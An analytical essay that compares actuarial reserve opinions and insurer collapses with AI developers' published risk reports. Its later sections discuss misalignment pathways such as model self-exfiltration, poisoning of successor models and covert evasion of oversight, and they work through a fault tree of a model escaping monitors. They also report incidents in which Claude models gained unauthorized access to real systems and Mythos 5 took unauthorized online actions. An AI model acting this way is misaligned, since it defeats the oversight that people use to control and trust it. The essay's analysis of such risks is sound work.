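*A Review of RMAD Disclosures* (Ahlgrim, 2019) found that the share of actuaries answering yes fell every year, from 33.6% for 2013 to 28.2% for 2017. *Risk of Material Adverse Deviation Study Note* (Brandt and Maxwell, 2023) put the share at about 30% in a more recent sample. Actuaries answered yes for 35.3% of shareholder-owned companies but only 9.8% of mutual insurers, which their policyholders own.

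Consultants warn less often than employees do. For 2017, 24.8% of consultants answered yes, compared with 34.0% of employees. One reason may be that consultants set higher thresholds, which make it easier to answer no. Fears and Ahlgrim (2018), in *Actuaries RMAD*, used a regression to compare thresholds based on surplus in the 2015 opinions. They found that consultants' thresholds were higher by about 2.4 percentage points of surplus, after controlling for the insurer's size, legal form and share of slow-paying business, among other things.

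People who argue for outside signers tend to assume that an outsider will be tougher on the company, and this result gives some reason to doubt that. But consultants may serve insurers that differ in ways the regression didn't account for, or employees may know about more risks. No study appears to have checked which group's answers are more accurate.

Regulators may learn more from an actuary's reasons than from the opinion's yes-or-no conclusion. In *Company Specific Risk Factors for SAO Users* (Brandt, Fears and colleagues, 2017), Julie Lederer, an actuary at Missouri's insurance department, judged that most opinions discussed company-specific risks appropriately. She gave the example of an insurer whose actuary had disclosed that staff were closing claims sooner. The state's examiner questioned the chief claims officer about it, and another actuary checked that the reserving method had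 been adjusted. Nobody seems to have counted how often such follow-up leads an insurer to change its reserve.

### Recent shortfalls and insurer failures

Reserves for several kinds of liability insurance have been falling short again. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Persistent Adverse Reserve Development* describes consistent adverse development from 2019 through the end of 2024, with no sign of a reversal in preliminary disclosures for the third quarter of 2025. It covers commercial auto liability across the industry and 20 insurers that concentrate on excess liability cover, which pays once a customer's main policy reaches its limit. These trends are in particular lines, and gains elsewhere may offset them in an all-industry total, so they can't be compared with S&P's $22 billion for 2002.

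However, actuaries gave fewer warnings each year from 2013 to 2017, shortly before these lines began to deteriorate. The fall was only about five percentage points and covered all kinds of insurer, so the timing may be a coincidence. But the fall is also what one would expect if actuaries, like managers, grow more confident after a few good years.

The main source on failures is a review by the insurance rating agency A.M. Best of companies that got into serious trouble from 1969 to 2010. PropertyCasualty360's *Workers Comp Reserve Risk* (2011) reports that inadequate pricing and deficient reserves together accounted for about 40% of cases, by far the largest cause, and natural catastrophes for about 7%.

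Comparing this with the Academy's earlier study, in which examiners blamed under-reserving for 58% of insolvencies, doesn't show whether opinions helped. The Academy allowed several causes for each insolvency, while A.M. Best combined reserves with pricing and counted companies that had triggered regulatory action without necessarily failing. The periods studied also overlap by almost two decades. The share of failed insurers whose actuary had called their reserves reasonable in the last opinion would be more useful, but no such count seems to exist.

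### Separating the actuary's error from management's

Most of this evidence measures the carried reserve, which the actuary doesn't choose. US accounting rules require insurers to record "management's best estimate", according to *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk* (2014). Suppose the imaginary insurer carries $37 million and the claims eventually cost $42 million, so the public sees a $5 million shortfall. The actuary's central estimate was $39.1 million, so $2.9 million of the shortfall was forecasting error and the other $2.1 million came from management carrying less than the actuary estimated. If management had carried $42 million, the public would have seen no shortfall, even though the actuary's estimate would still have been $2.9 million too low.

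The distinction can change a study's results. *Earnings Smoothing, Executive Compensation, and Corporate Governance* measured managers' bias directly instead of estimating it. Managers with larger bonuses and stock awards tended to choose reserves that lowered reported profit, which simple greed would not predict. Manipulation was also more likely under certain board structures, a pattern that did not appear with the traditional measures.

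State regulators could score each actuary by comparing the estimates in the confidential summaries with what the claims later cost. They could subtract the average error for the same kind of insurance in the same year and publish the results without naming any company. No state appears to have done so.

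## What happened when signed reserves proved badly wrong?

After an insurer fails, investigators can question its actuary under oath and read what management withheld, so they can often tell whose mistake a bad estimate was. Courts and official inquiries have examined HIH in Australia, Independent Insurance and Equitable Life in Britain, and a group of American health insurers that used the consulting firm Milliman. In each case, an actuary supplied or certified a forecast of what an insurer would owe, and the insurer then failed or stopped accepting new customers. None of these cases involved the American opinion on property and casualty reserves.

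An actuary whose estimate proves badly wrong has a good defence if the error came from false data or from events that nobody could have foreseen, but not if it came from a poor method or from giving in to pressure from the client.

### HIH and its consulting actuary

HIH was Australia's second-largest insurer when it collapsed in March 2001 with debts of about A$5.3 billion, according to The Independent's *Commission calls for criminal charges in HIH scandal*. Its consulting actuary was David Slee, but Australian law gave an actuary's signature little weight. Finnis's account of Australian general insurance calls the actuary's statutory role "peripheral". The Insurance Act mentioned independent actuarial advice on reserves, but the regulator of the time treated it as a last resort.

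The regulator relied on a formula instead. ANZSOG's *Australian Prudential Regulation Authority* (2005), a case study from a school of government, quotes the rule that an insurer's assets had to exceed its liabilities by the greatest of A$2 million, 20% of annual premium income and 15% of its provisions for outstanding claims. The formula used the insurer's own figure for its reserve. The imaginary car insurer, with $100 million of premiums and a surplus of $20 million, would just pass. If its reserve were $5 million too low, its true surplus would be $15 million and it ought to fail, but it would still pass. The Royal Commission that investigated HIH's collapse found that all three of the company's licensed insurers had been operating below the minimum beforehand.

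Slee got 70% of his work from HIH and was "almost an employee", according to AILA's *Conference issue 2014* (2014), an insurance lawyers' account of the failure. He had a strong financial reason to keep the client, though this doesn't prove that he shaded his estimates to please HIH.

The same account describes "chronic under-reserving in liability classes" and a low asset base, which together left a deficiency of A$4.5 billion. HIH took on some of these problems when it bought FAI, a weak insurer, in 1998.

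The Royal Commission's report gives only limited support to the actuary's best defence, that HIH deceived outsiders, including its actuaries, with false accounts. In the passages quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *HIH Debacle* (2003), the commission found no case of wholesale fraud and thought that most of the possible wrongdoing came from a wish "to paper over the ever-widening cracks" in the company. If so, much of the deception was a response to existing losses and can't explain why the reserves had been too low to begin with. Bad luck is also a weak explanation, because chance should sometimes have made the reserves too high.

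The method was probably part of the problem. Australian rules didn't require insurers to hold a safety margin above the estimate, so even an unbiased estimate would fall short about half the time. The rules also didn't prescribe the interest rate for discounting, which means reducing a reserve to reflect the investment income an insurer will earn before it pays. A claim of $100 million due in five years needs a reserve of $78 million if the insurer assumes 5% interest, but only $71 million at 7%. An insurer could therefore improve its profit by assuming a higher rate, even if its estimates of the claims stayed the same.

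Justice Neville Owen, who led the Royal Commission, reported in April 2003. Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse* lists under-pricing and under-reserving first in its summary of his findings. Owen referred 56 possible breaches of the law for investigation. A court had already ordered the founder and former chief executive, Ray Williams, and a fellow director, Rodney Adler, to pay nearly A$8 million in compensation, and had banned Williams from acting as a director for 10 years and Adler for 20. That case was about a payment to a company Adler controlled, not the reserves.

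HIH's last months suggest what an earlier check might have done. On 1 January 2001, HIH put part of its business into a joint venture with the insurer Allianz. According to Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*, HIH's share of the premiums went into a trust, and the partners could take out surplus cash only after an actuarial assessment confirmed that enough remained to cover the reserves. The first assessment was due in May. An insurer with sound reserves should have been able to wait until then, but HIH needed the money sooner to pay old claims, and it collapsed in March.

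New Australian rules took effect in July 2002, while the Royal Commission was still sitting. They required general insurers to appoint an actuary approved by the regulator and obtain the actuary's written advice on their claims liabilities. Insurers also had to hold enough above the central estimate to give the reserve at least a 75% chance of being sufficient. The imaginary insurer would need about $42.5 million under these rules, assuming the bell-shaped distribution used earlier. In the United States it could hold $35 million, which has about a one-in-five chance of being enough, and still receive a "reasonable" opinion.

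The Australian rule leaves management much less room to bargain. But the actuary still has to estimate the centre and spread of the distribution, and if the central estimate is $10 million too low, a $3.4 million margin covers only about a third of the error.

The regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), had missed the warning signs. The government accepted in principle Owen's recommendation to replace APRA's non-executive board with a full-time executive group (Australian Treasury, 2003).

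### Independent Insurance and the missing claims

Independent Insurance was a fast-growing British company with 500,000 private policyholders. Mark Trayhorn, of the consulting firm Watson Wyatt, was its actuary and estimated its incurred but not reported claims. Britain didn't require a signed actuarial opinion from general insurers outside the Lloyd's market, so the directors alone were legally responsible for the reserve in the accounts. The board met on 5 March 2001 to sign off the 2000 accounts.

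By then, prosecutors said at a later criminal trial, managers had been hiding claims. Trayhorn gave evidence against the managers. Friel, in *Indie sprung £100m of claims on Watson Wyatt*, reported that Trayhorn accused Independent of holding back crucial information and making accurate projections virtually impossible. According to Accountancy Age's *Bright defends Independent Insurance audit cover-up claims*, prosecutors told the jury that an internal audit of the company's London Market business had found reserves of only £6.4 million for £17.7 million of claims, or 36 pence per pound. Michael Bright, the founder and managing director, denied that anyone had suppressed the audit report to keep it from Trayhorn.

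Projecting the final cost from reported claims magnifies this kind of omission. If reported claims usually grow by a fifth before all are settled, leaving $10 million of them off the computer system lowers the actuary's estimate by $12 million.

In early March 2001, the company disclosed three reinsurance contracts that its actuaries and its auditor, KPMG, thought "too good to be true", according to the prosecution's account in Insurance Post's *Contracts "too good to be true"*. KPMG asked Bright to confirm in writing that there were no other contracts or side terms. He signed the letter on the day of the board meeting.

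Independent reported a profit of £22 million for 2000, but it had actually made a loss, according to Claims Journal (2007), writing after the trial. In April 2001 the company reported a good first quarter, and in May it said it expected to raise about $211 million from shareholders. Watson Wyatt then expressed "reservations" about the liabilities, and the fundraising never happened. The stock exchange suspended the shares, and three weeks later a court put the company into liquidation. Insurance Journal (2001), which described these events at the time, added that the liquidators had found at least $87.2 million of claims apparently missing from the books.

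The jury convicted three managers. The judge sentenced Bright to seven years in prison, the finance director Dennis Lomas to four and the deputy managing director Philip Condon to three. He called Bright "undoubtedly the architect" of the fraud, according to The Independent's *Insurance chief Bright jailed for seven years*. Bright blamed his staff, saying they had hidden claims because they were afraid of him. Condon told the court that he hadn't known the extent of the under-reserving and hadn't tried to keep information from the actuaries, Insurance Times reported.

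Trayhorn's defence is the most convincing in these cases, because the people who supplied his data went to prison for fraud. An American actuary deceived in the same way would probably have complied with the profession's standard on data, which doesn't require a search for falsified records. Still, a letter from Bright seems a weak reason to stop suspecting the reinsurance contracts, since he had more reason than anyone to lie about them. The auditor could have written to the reinsurers instead, and checking a sample of paper claim files against the computer system might have exposed the missing claims.

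In 2002 US regulators dropped a proposal that a company officer certify the data behind the actuary's opinion. Bright's letter was a similar written assurance from a top executive. It did not stop the fraud at Independent but gave prosecutors a document he had signed, which is a reason to ask for such letters but not to rely on them.

### Equitable Life and the actuary who ran the company

The near-collapse of Equitable Life, the world's oldest mutual life insurer, led to reform of the British actuarial profession. Life insurers had to have an appointed actuary, who certified their liabilities in annual returns to the regulator and had a duty to keep the board informed. This position was stronger than the ones Slee and Trayhorn had held, but it failed at Equitable Life because of who held it.

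From the 1950s until 1988, Equitable sold pensions with a guaranteed annuity rate. Customers who retired could turn their fund into a yearly income at the guaranteed rate or the market rate, whichever was higher. If the guaranteed rate was 10% and the market rate had fallen to 7%, a customer with a fund of £100,000 was entitled to £10,000 a year. That income would cost about £143,000 at the market rate, so Equitable would have to pay the extra £43,000.

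Equitable thought it could avoid that cost because part of each fund was a final bonus, paid at the company's discretion. If £30,000 of the £100,000 was final bonus, Equitable could withhold it from a customer who insisted on the guarantee, leaving £70,000. At the guaranteed 10%, that gives £7,000 a year, the same as the full fund at the market rate. On this reasoning, the guarantee cost nothing and needed no reserve. Equitable made no explicit provision for the guarantees until 1998, according to a paper for Equitable Life Members.

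In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Equitable couldn't use bonuses in this way. The ruling left the company with a liability of about £1.5 billion. Geneva Association (2016) found that policies with the guarantee made up 20% of Equitable's liabilities that year, and that the company did not have the reserves to pay for them. Equitable closed to new business on 8 December.

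Roy Ranson became the appointed actuary in 1982 and was also the chief executive from 1991 to 1997. Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, investigated for the government. A minister told Parliament that Penrose had found that Ranson did not tell the board about management's decisions, between 1983 and 1993, to recover the cost of the guarantees from final bonuses (Hansard, 2004). The minister concluded that the society's own actions had brought on the crisis.

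The appointed actuary could have told the board in a sentence that omitting the reserve depended on a right to cut bonuses that customers might challenge. The actuary didn't have to predict the Lords' ruling to see that risk. Ranson's successors could still argue that few people expected the Lords to rule as they did, and under the American definition, a ruling after the date of the accounts would not put an opinion in error.

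The court case does not fully explain Equitable Life's problems. In the *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry*, Penrose says that the guarantees contributed to them, but that the position is "more complicated than that". The Geneva Association also points to overly generous bonuses. A company that has paid out its spare assets for years has less left when a court rules against it.

Penrose put most of the blame on Equitable's senior managers and directors, but also criticized the government's actuaries. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman later described the appointed actuary as a "whistle-blower" on whom the regulators relied. An appointed actuary who was also chief executive, as Equitable's had been, could hardly be expected to report himself. The Ombudsman also found that officials had noticed the bonus policy but failed to consider its implications, although Equitable had disclosed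 the guarantees in its returns. The regulators had enough information to question the policy themselves, but they left that to the actuary.

### How Britain and Australia changed the actuary's job

The profession set up its own inquiry, the Corley Committee, thirteen days after Equitable closed to new business. The committee's report (2001), published the following September, focused on professional guidance. Penrose was harsher. *Matters affecting the UK Profession*, by Pomery and Brown, the presidents of the two British actuarial bodies, lists among his criticisms too little challenge, "woolly standards", conflicts of interest and discipline that was "not proactive".

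When Penrose's report came out in March 2004, the government asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the whole actuarial profession. Daykin (2012) recalls that the review covered the regulation of actuaries, competition in the market for actuarial services, and the future of the Government Actuary's Department. IPE reported that Morris had no reason to doubt that the overwhelming majority of actuaries were "dedicated, skilled professionals", but thought the profession faced "quite serious problems".

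His central recommendation was to put the profession's regulation under the independent oversight of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) (Brown and Pomery, *The Profession 2005 and Beyond*, 2005). The FRC soon set up a Board for Actuarial Standards, and another of its boards, the Professional Oversight Board, took over supervision of the profession in April 2006 (Professional Oversight Board, *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations made to it*, 2006). In the United States, by contrast, the profession still writes its own standards and judges its own members.

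At the end of 2004, the regulator abolished the post of appointed actuary in life insurance and made boards responsible for the liabilities, with actuaries to advise them. Australia, by contrast, had just made an actuary compulsory in general insurance. Both changes make sense given what had gone wrong. Equitable's directors had left too much to an actuary who was also their chief executive, while HIH's directors could treat an actuary's advice as optional.

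### The health co-operatives and Milliman

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created 23 non-profit health insurers, known as CO-OPs, with federal loans. CoOportunity Health in Iowa borrowed $145 million in 2012 and began covering claims in January 2014. It lost $163 million in about a year, more than it had borrowed, and a court ordered its liquidation on 2 March 2015. Most of the others eventually closed too.

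CoOportunity had hired Milliman in 2011 to help it win the loan, set its premiums and do other actuarial work. According to the liquidator's petition, as quoted in the Iowa Supreme Court's *Ommen v. Ringlee* (2020), Milliman certified a feasibility study and a business plan. These were not reserve estimates, because the company had not yet sold any policies. The case is still relevant because an actuary vouched for a forecast that proved badly wrong, and the liquidator sued.

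The liquidator accused Milliman of negligence, breach of duty and misrepresentation, some of it reckless or intentional. He alleged that the contract gave the firm an improper reason to persuade federal officials to fund the co-operative. Under the contract, the founders owed Milliman nothing if the co-operative dissolved without receiving start-up money. He also alleged that Milliman never told the government about this financial interest. The court assumed the facts in his petition were true, as courts do at that stage, but nobody has proved them.

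The natural defence is that no one could have forecast this market. A new insurer has no claims history to project from, and in 2014 no one knew how many people would sign up under the new law or how sick they would be. Louisiana's insurance commissioner, James Donelon (2015), similarly told Congress that the program had launched "at the worst possible time", with the market in upheaval. His office also sued Milliman over the failure of Louisiana's co-operative. CoOportunity's liquidators sued both Milliman and the federal government. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2018) stresses that CO-OPs, unlike other insurers, had to offer plans to individuals and small groups on the new exchanges.

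The failure of so many CO-OPs at once suggests a common shock. But officials in Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana and Nevada all brought claims against Milliman, so a mistake by a shared adviser could also have contributed. Even if no one could have foreseen the losses, the uncertainty was foreseeable, and a careful actuary could have shown the government what would happen if claims came in 30% above plan. Expert witnesses would need to address whether Milliman's forecasts presented that danger fairly, and the dispute over who should hear them lasted for years.

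Holding the directors responsible was also difficult. Lexis Legal News (2020) reported that the liquidator in Kentucky failed to produce enough evidence of gross negligence by the co-operative's board.

### What arbitration did to the lawsuits

CoOportunity's contract with Milliman sent "any dispute" about the firm's work to private arbitration. It also capped what CoOportunity could recover for malpractice at three times Milliman's fees and ruled out lost profits, consequential damages and punitive damages. It required the arbitrators to apply New York law in confidence. Schmidt, Byrd and Raupp (2020), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the liquidators' appeal to the US Supreme Court, lists these terms among the reasons why their clients had tried to disavow the whole contract. (According to the dissenting judge in Iowa, the cap did not apply to intentional fraud or wilful misconduct.)

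On 3 April 2020 the Iowa Supreme Court held that the liquidator had to arbitrate. It reasoned that he was suing for CoOportunity's losses and so stood "in the shoes of" the company, which had agreed to the arbitration clause. He couldn't disavow a contract that Milliman had already performed, or keep only the parts he liked. The court added that arbitration changed the forum and left the claims intact.

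Justice Brent Appel dissented. He argued that the insurance commissioner acts for policyholders and the public when winding up an insurer, and that private parties shouldn't be able to sign away the public's right to an open trial. He also pointed out that the ruling split the case between arbitrators in New York, who would hear the claims against Milliman, and an Iowa court, which would hear the claims that the founders had conspired with Milliman.

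The Louisiana Supreme Court reached the opposite result 24 days later in *Donelon v. Shilling* (2020), which involved the same firm and much the same clause. The court held that state law let the commissioner choose where to sue and that a private contract couldn't take that choice away. Federal law normally favours arbitration clauses, but another federal statute protects state laws that regulate insurance, and the court found that Louisiana's law qualified.

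The losing side in each state asked the US Supreme Court to review the case. The Court turned down the Iowa liquidators on 1 March 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ommen v. Milliman Inc*, and also turned down Milliman in the Louisiana case, so the answer still depends on the state. The accountants' national institute had filed a brief in the Louisiana case, as Certpool's *Milliman, Inc. v. James J. Donelon* shows, presumably because accountants' contracts contain similar clauses.

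The cap matters more for deterrence than the arbitration clause does. If Milliman's fees had been $1 million, the cap would have limited its liability for negligence to $3 million, less than 2% of CoOportunity's loss. Even with a 10% chance of losing a negligence case, the expected cost would have been only $300,000, and the job would still have been worth taking.

Arbitration also weakens the deterrent. A public trial would have shown other actuaries what a court expected of a competent forecast for a new insurer. It might also have damaged the firm's reputation, a harm that a fee-based cap can't limit. A confidential hearing does neither, and no result of the Iowa arbitration seems to be public. The delay is also a problem, since six years after CoOportunity's liquidation the parties had only just finished arguing about where to hold the case.

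Lawmakers could fix much of this for signed opinions. The Iowa majority noted that the liquidator had not identified any duty that Milliman owed under a statute rather than its contract. It distinguished a 2011 Ohio case in which a liquidator was allowed to sue the auditor Ernst & Young in court, because the claims there rested on an auditor's statutory duties. State law requires the appointed actuary's signed opinion, so a liquidator suing over one might have a better argument than CoOportunity's did.

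The majority also noted that neither Iowa's legislature nor its insurance commissioner had prohibited arbitration clauses in these contracts. The NAIC's model rule for insurers' auditors already solves this problem. It lets an auditor agree to arbitrate, but if the insurer fails, the official who takes it over decides whether the clause applies. Extending the rule to actuaries would cost solvent insurers nothing.

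### Causes and missing safeguards

The table gives the most likely main cause of each failure. The entry for CoOportunity is provisional because no court or arbitrator has published findings on Milliman's work.

| Insurer | Main cause | How good is the actuary's defence? | Safeguard that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIH | Reserves too low for years, with an actuary who depended on HIH for most of his work | Weak: deception explains only part of the shortfall | A compulsory valuation with a safety margin, checked by a second actuary |
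| Independent Insurance | Managers hid claims from the actuary | Strong: a jury convicted the managers | An audit that traced claim files into the data and confirmed contracts with the reinsurers |
| Equitable Life | No reserve for a known guarantee, and one man as both chief executive and appointed actuary | Weak: the ruling was a surprise, but the risk was not | A ban on holding both posts |
| CoOportunity Health | A forecast for a new market with no claims history | Untested | A second forecast, before the government lent, from an actuary with no stake in the loan |

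## What risk estimates do AI developers publish?

An actuary's opinion covers one kind of claim, a dollar estimate of what an insurer owes. AI developers mix several kinds of claim in a single risk report, and outsiders can check some of them far more easily than others. The table gives an example of each. The last row comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", and the rest come from Anthropic.

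| Kind of claim | Example | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | A model scored 0.613 on a test of AI research | Someone repeats the test |
| Capability threshold | AI has not yet doubled the pace of AI progress | Data on progress, if people agree how to measure its pace |
| Verbal rating | The risk of catastrophic sabotage is "very low but not negligible" | Very little, unless the words have definitions |
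| Numerical probability | The chance of a catastrophe from novel bioweapons is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade | A long record of similar estimates |
| Dated forecast | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | It hasn't arrived by the end of 2027 |

### Test results and capability thresholds

The score of 0.613 is for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model when the company published its first full risk report in February 2026. A score below 0.6, a threshold the test's designer chose by judgment, would have ruled out that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher. Since the test didn't rule this out, Anthropic relied on other evidence, including a survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought the model had a better than even chance of becoming able to replace such a researcher within three months, given better tools.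 Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends partly on trusting these employees' judgment more than the test.

The February report also describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, an older model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. That is about 2.5 times as high, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger safeguards. But 2.8 times 25% is 70%, which is within the margin of error, so the model could have been on either side of the threshold. Anthropic sensibly applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

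The wording of a threshold matters as much as the measurement. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, not researchers' productivity. If researchers became twice as productive but had to wait for the same scarce chips, progress might speed up by only a third.

In May, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the change would help it track the threat better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give these people significant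 help, but judged that the models did not meet the new threshold. An actuary can get the same effect by choosing a higher materiality standard. Anthropic published the change, so readers can at least apply the old wording themselves.

### How the August report builds up misalignment risk

In its August report, Anthropic tried to build its misalignment rating from separate components. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the structure. Anthropic started with the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour by two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", despite the company's safeguards. It listed eight pathways to such harm, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control or poisoning its successors' training data.

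Anthropic then considered misalignment that arises naturally in training and leads to harm through one of those pathways. It may already know about the misalignment. If it doesn't, the misalignment may be pervasive, which means it would affect a wide range of situations, or it may appear only in particular contexts. For each of these types,

expected harm = likelihood × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

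and the three products add up to the risk from the eight pathways. Most of the terms got a word where a number might stand:

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and limited to some contexts | No separate rating | Low | Low |

The formula is sound, since every case falls under exactly one type, but nobody can do the multiplication. For pervasive misalignment, if "very low" means 1% and "somewhat low" means 30%, safeguards would let through 0.3% of the possible harm on average. If the words mean 0.1% and 10%, the figure is 0.01%, thirty times smaller. Anthropic also gave no rating for the harm itself, which could be enormous.

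The terms also depend on one another, a problem that inflation causes in insurance reserving. Many of the ratings assume that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic itself notes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The blogger also disputes the "somewhat low" rating in the table, arguing that if Anthropic had failed to notice pervasive misalignment, it probably wouldn't have contained the harm either.

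The table excludes two kinds of risk that Anthropic rated as low: harm through pathways the company didn't list, and misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument about unlisted pathways unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that the company tried its best to think of them. The criticism is fair, but actuaries do no better with unforeseen sources of claims ("the next asbestos"), which they may leave out of a central estimate.

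### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic used nearly the same words in February. In April, it rated the risk from its new model Mythos Preview as "Very low, but higher than for previous models", so the label stayed the same even though the risk had risen. In August, Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment was "low".

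In June, Anthropic corrected a document about Mythos 5 that gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" further on. It changed the summary to "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). A reader couldn't have worked out from the evidence which word was wrong.

The rise in August followed a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because an outside contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests.

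Anthropic nevertheless wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as The Next Web reported, and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic had rated engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

A company can still be right to raise a rating because of uncertainty alone, if the rating stands for an average. Suppose a company is sure the risk is 0.1%, then decides there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the risk is 5%. The average rises to 0.59%, nearly six times as high, although the company's best guess is still 0.1%.

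The August report covered events up to 15 July, but the incidents that changed the rating became public later, and Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from the British test when it published the report on 14 August. An actuarial opinion has a single cut-off date for new information, whereas readers of this report would have to work out which later events Anthropic had taken into account and how fully.

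Anthropic hasn't always used "very low" and "low" consistently. In February, its summary table rated the risk from automated research "very low", while the text rated it "low". In August, Anthropic rated the risk "low", with less confidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, says the rating "stays" at low.

In the February report, Anthropic also described two different quantities as "very low but not negligible" for sabotage. It defined both, as an actuary must. "Marginal" risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models, and "absolute" risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If there were five such developers and their risks simply added up, the absolute risk would be about five times the marginal risk, so a phrase that fits both can't be very precise.

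### A rating based on wrong facts

The August report also corrected an earlier rating. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block conversations that might help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without checks that could have stopped even a poorly resourced attacker.

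In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic listed the users who could avoid the filters: up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and government staff with security clearances. The list omitted the 50,000 contractors. Anthropic now says it had not considered the platforms as a source of risk, and it has revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

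To check whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had an AI model search every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from attempts to test the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This case would probably meet the American definition of an actuarial opinion in error. Anthropic relied on a list that was wrong on the day it published, and it would have chosen a different rating had it known. The reassuring search doesn't change that. Unlike an actuary, Anthropic had no deadline for reporting the error, and the public learned of the revised rating about four months after the gap closed. Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing the correction.

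The company also concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely. If so, the discovery is relevant to its other ratings too, because each depends on safeguards that somebody has to switch on.

### How to put numbers on a risk

Engineers have long calculated the chance of accidents that have never happened by breaking them into steps. In a fault tree, an analyst starts from the accident and works backwards to the failures that could combine to cause it. Suppose a model can escape only if it tries to (10%), monitoring misses the attempt (20%) and the network controls then fail (5%). If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, multiplying them gives a 0.1% chance of escape.

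An event tree runs forwards from a starting event. Anthropic's August report, as described by thezvi, contains a simple one for novel bioweapons. The company put the chance that a given group attempts to make such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then releases the weapon, deliberately or accidentally, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a range for one group from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. The published range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher at both ends, as it would be for ten such groups.

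The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, partly because the analyst multiplied all the low figures together and then all the high ones. The steps are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so a simulation that drew each figure at random from its range would give a narrower interval for the middle 90% of results. It wouldn't correct ranges that were themselves wrong, and thezvi thinks 5–20% is far too low, especially for accidents.

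Where data are missing, experts have to supply the figures. In a formal elicitation, an organizer asks several experts for probabilities or ranges, often shows them one another's reasons, and lets them revise their answers before combining them. Anthropic's staff survey was similar but informal. It also asked how much more productive the model made people, and the answers ranged from 30% to 700%, a disagreement that the median of 100% would not have shown on its own.

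A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on its causes. It can therefore handle the shared assumptions that make Anthropic's formula hard to use. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model can hide its behaviour from monitors. If it can, there is a 10% chance that it has dangerous misalignment nobody has noticed, and safeguards would miss 80% of the harm. If it can't, those figures are 0.1% and 5%. The network gives an expected loss of about 0.4% of the possible harm, nearly all of it from the case in which the model can hide. An analyst who averaged each factor separately and multiplied the averages would get 0.05%, about an eighth of the correct figure.

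The network also shows how much a new fact should change the estimate. For example, staff might catch the model evading a monitor. If that was 50% likely for a model with the ability to hide and 1% likely for one without it, the 5% probability would rise to about 72%. With a verbal rating, people have to decide each time how much to change it. That decision was "genuinely contested inside the company" in August, according to a review of the report that Anthropic commissioned from its own model, Claude.

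### Forecasts with dates

The AI Futures Project puts dates on its forecasts, which makes them much easier to judge. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, moved them sharply earlier. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

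Insurers also revise their estimates every year, but they can compare the old forecast with new payments. The AI Futures Project is revising a forecast of something that will happen once, if at all. Its forecast for 2027 also makes an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown. If the forecast fails, people could argue about whether Anthropic's pause in releasing new models qualified.

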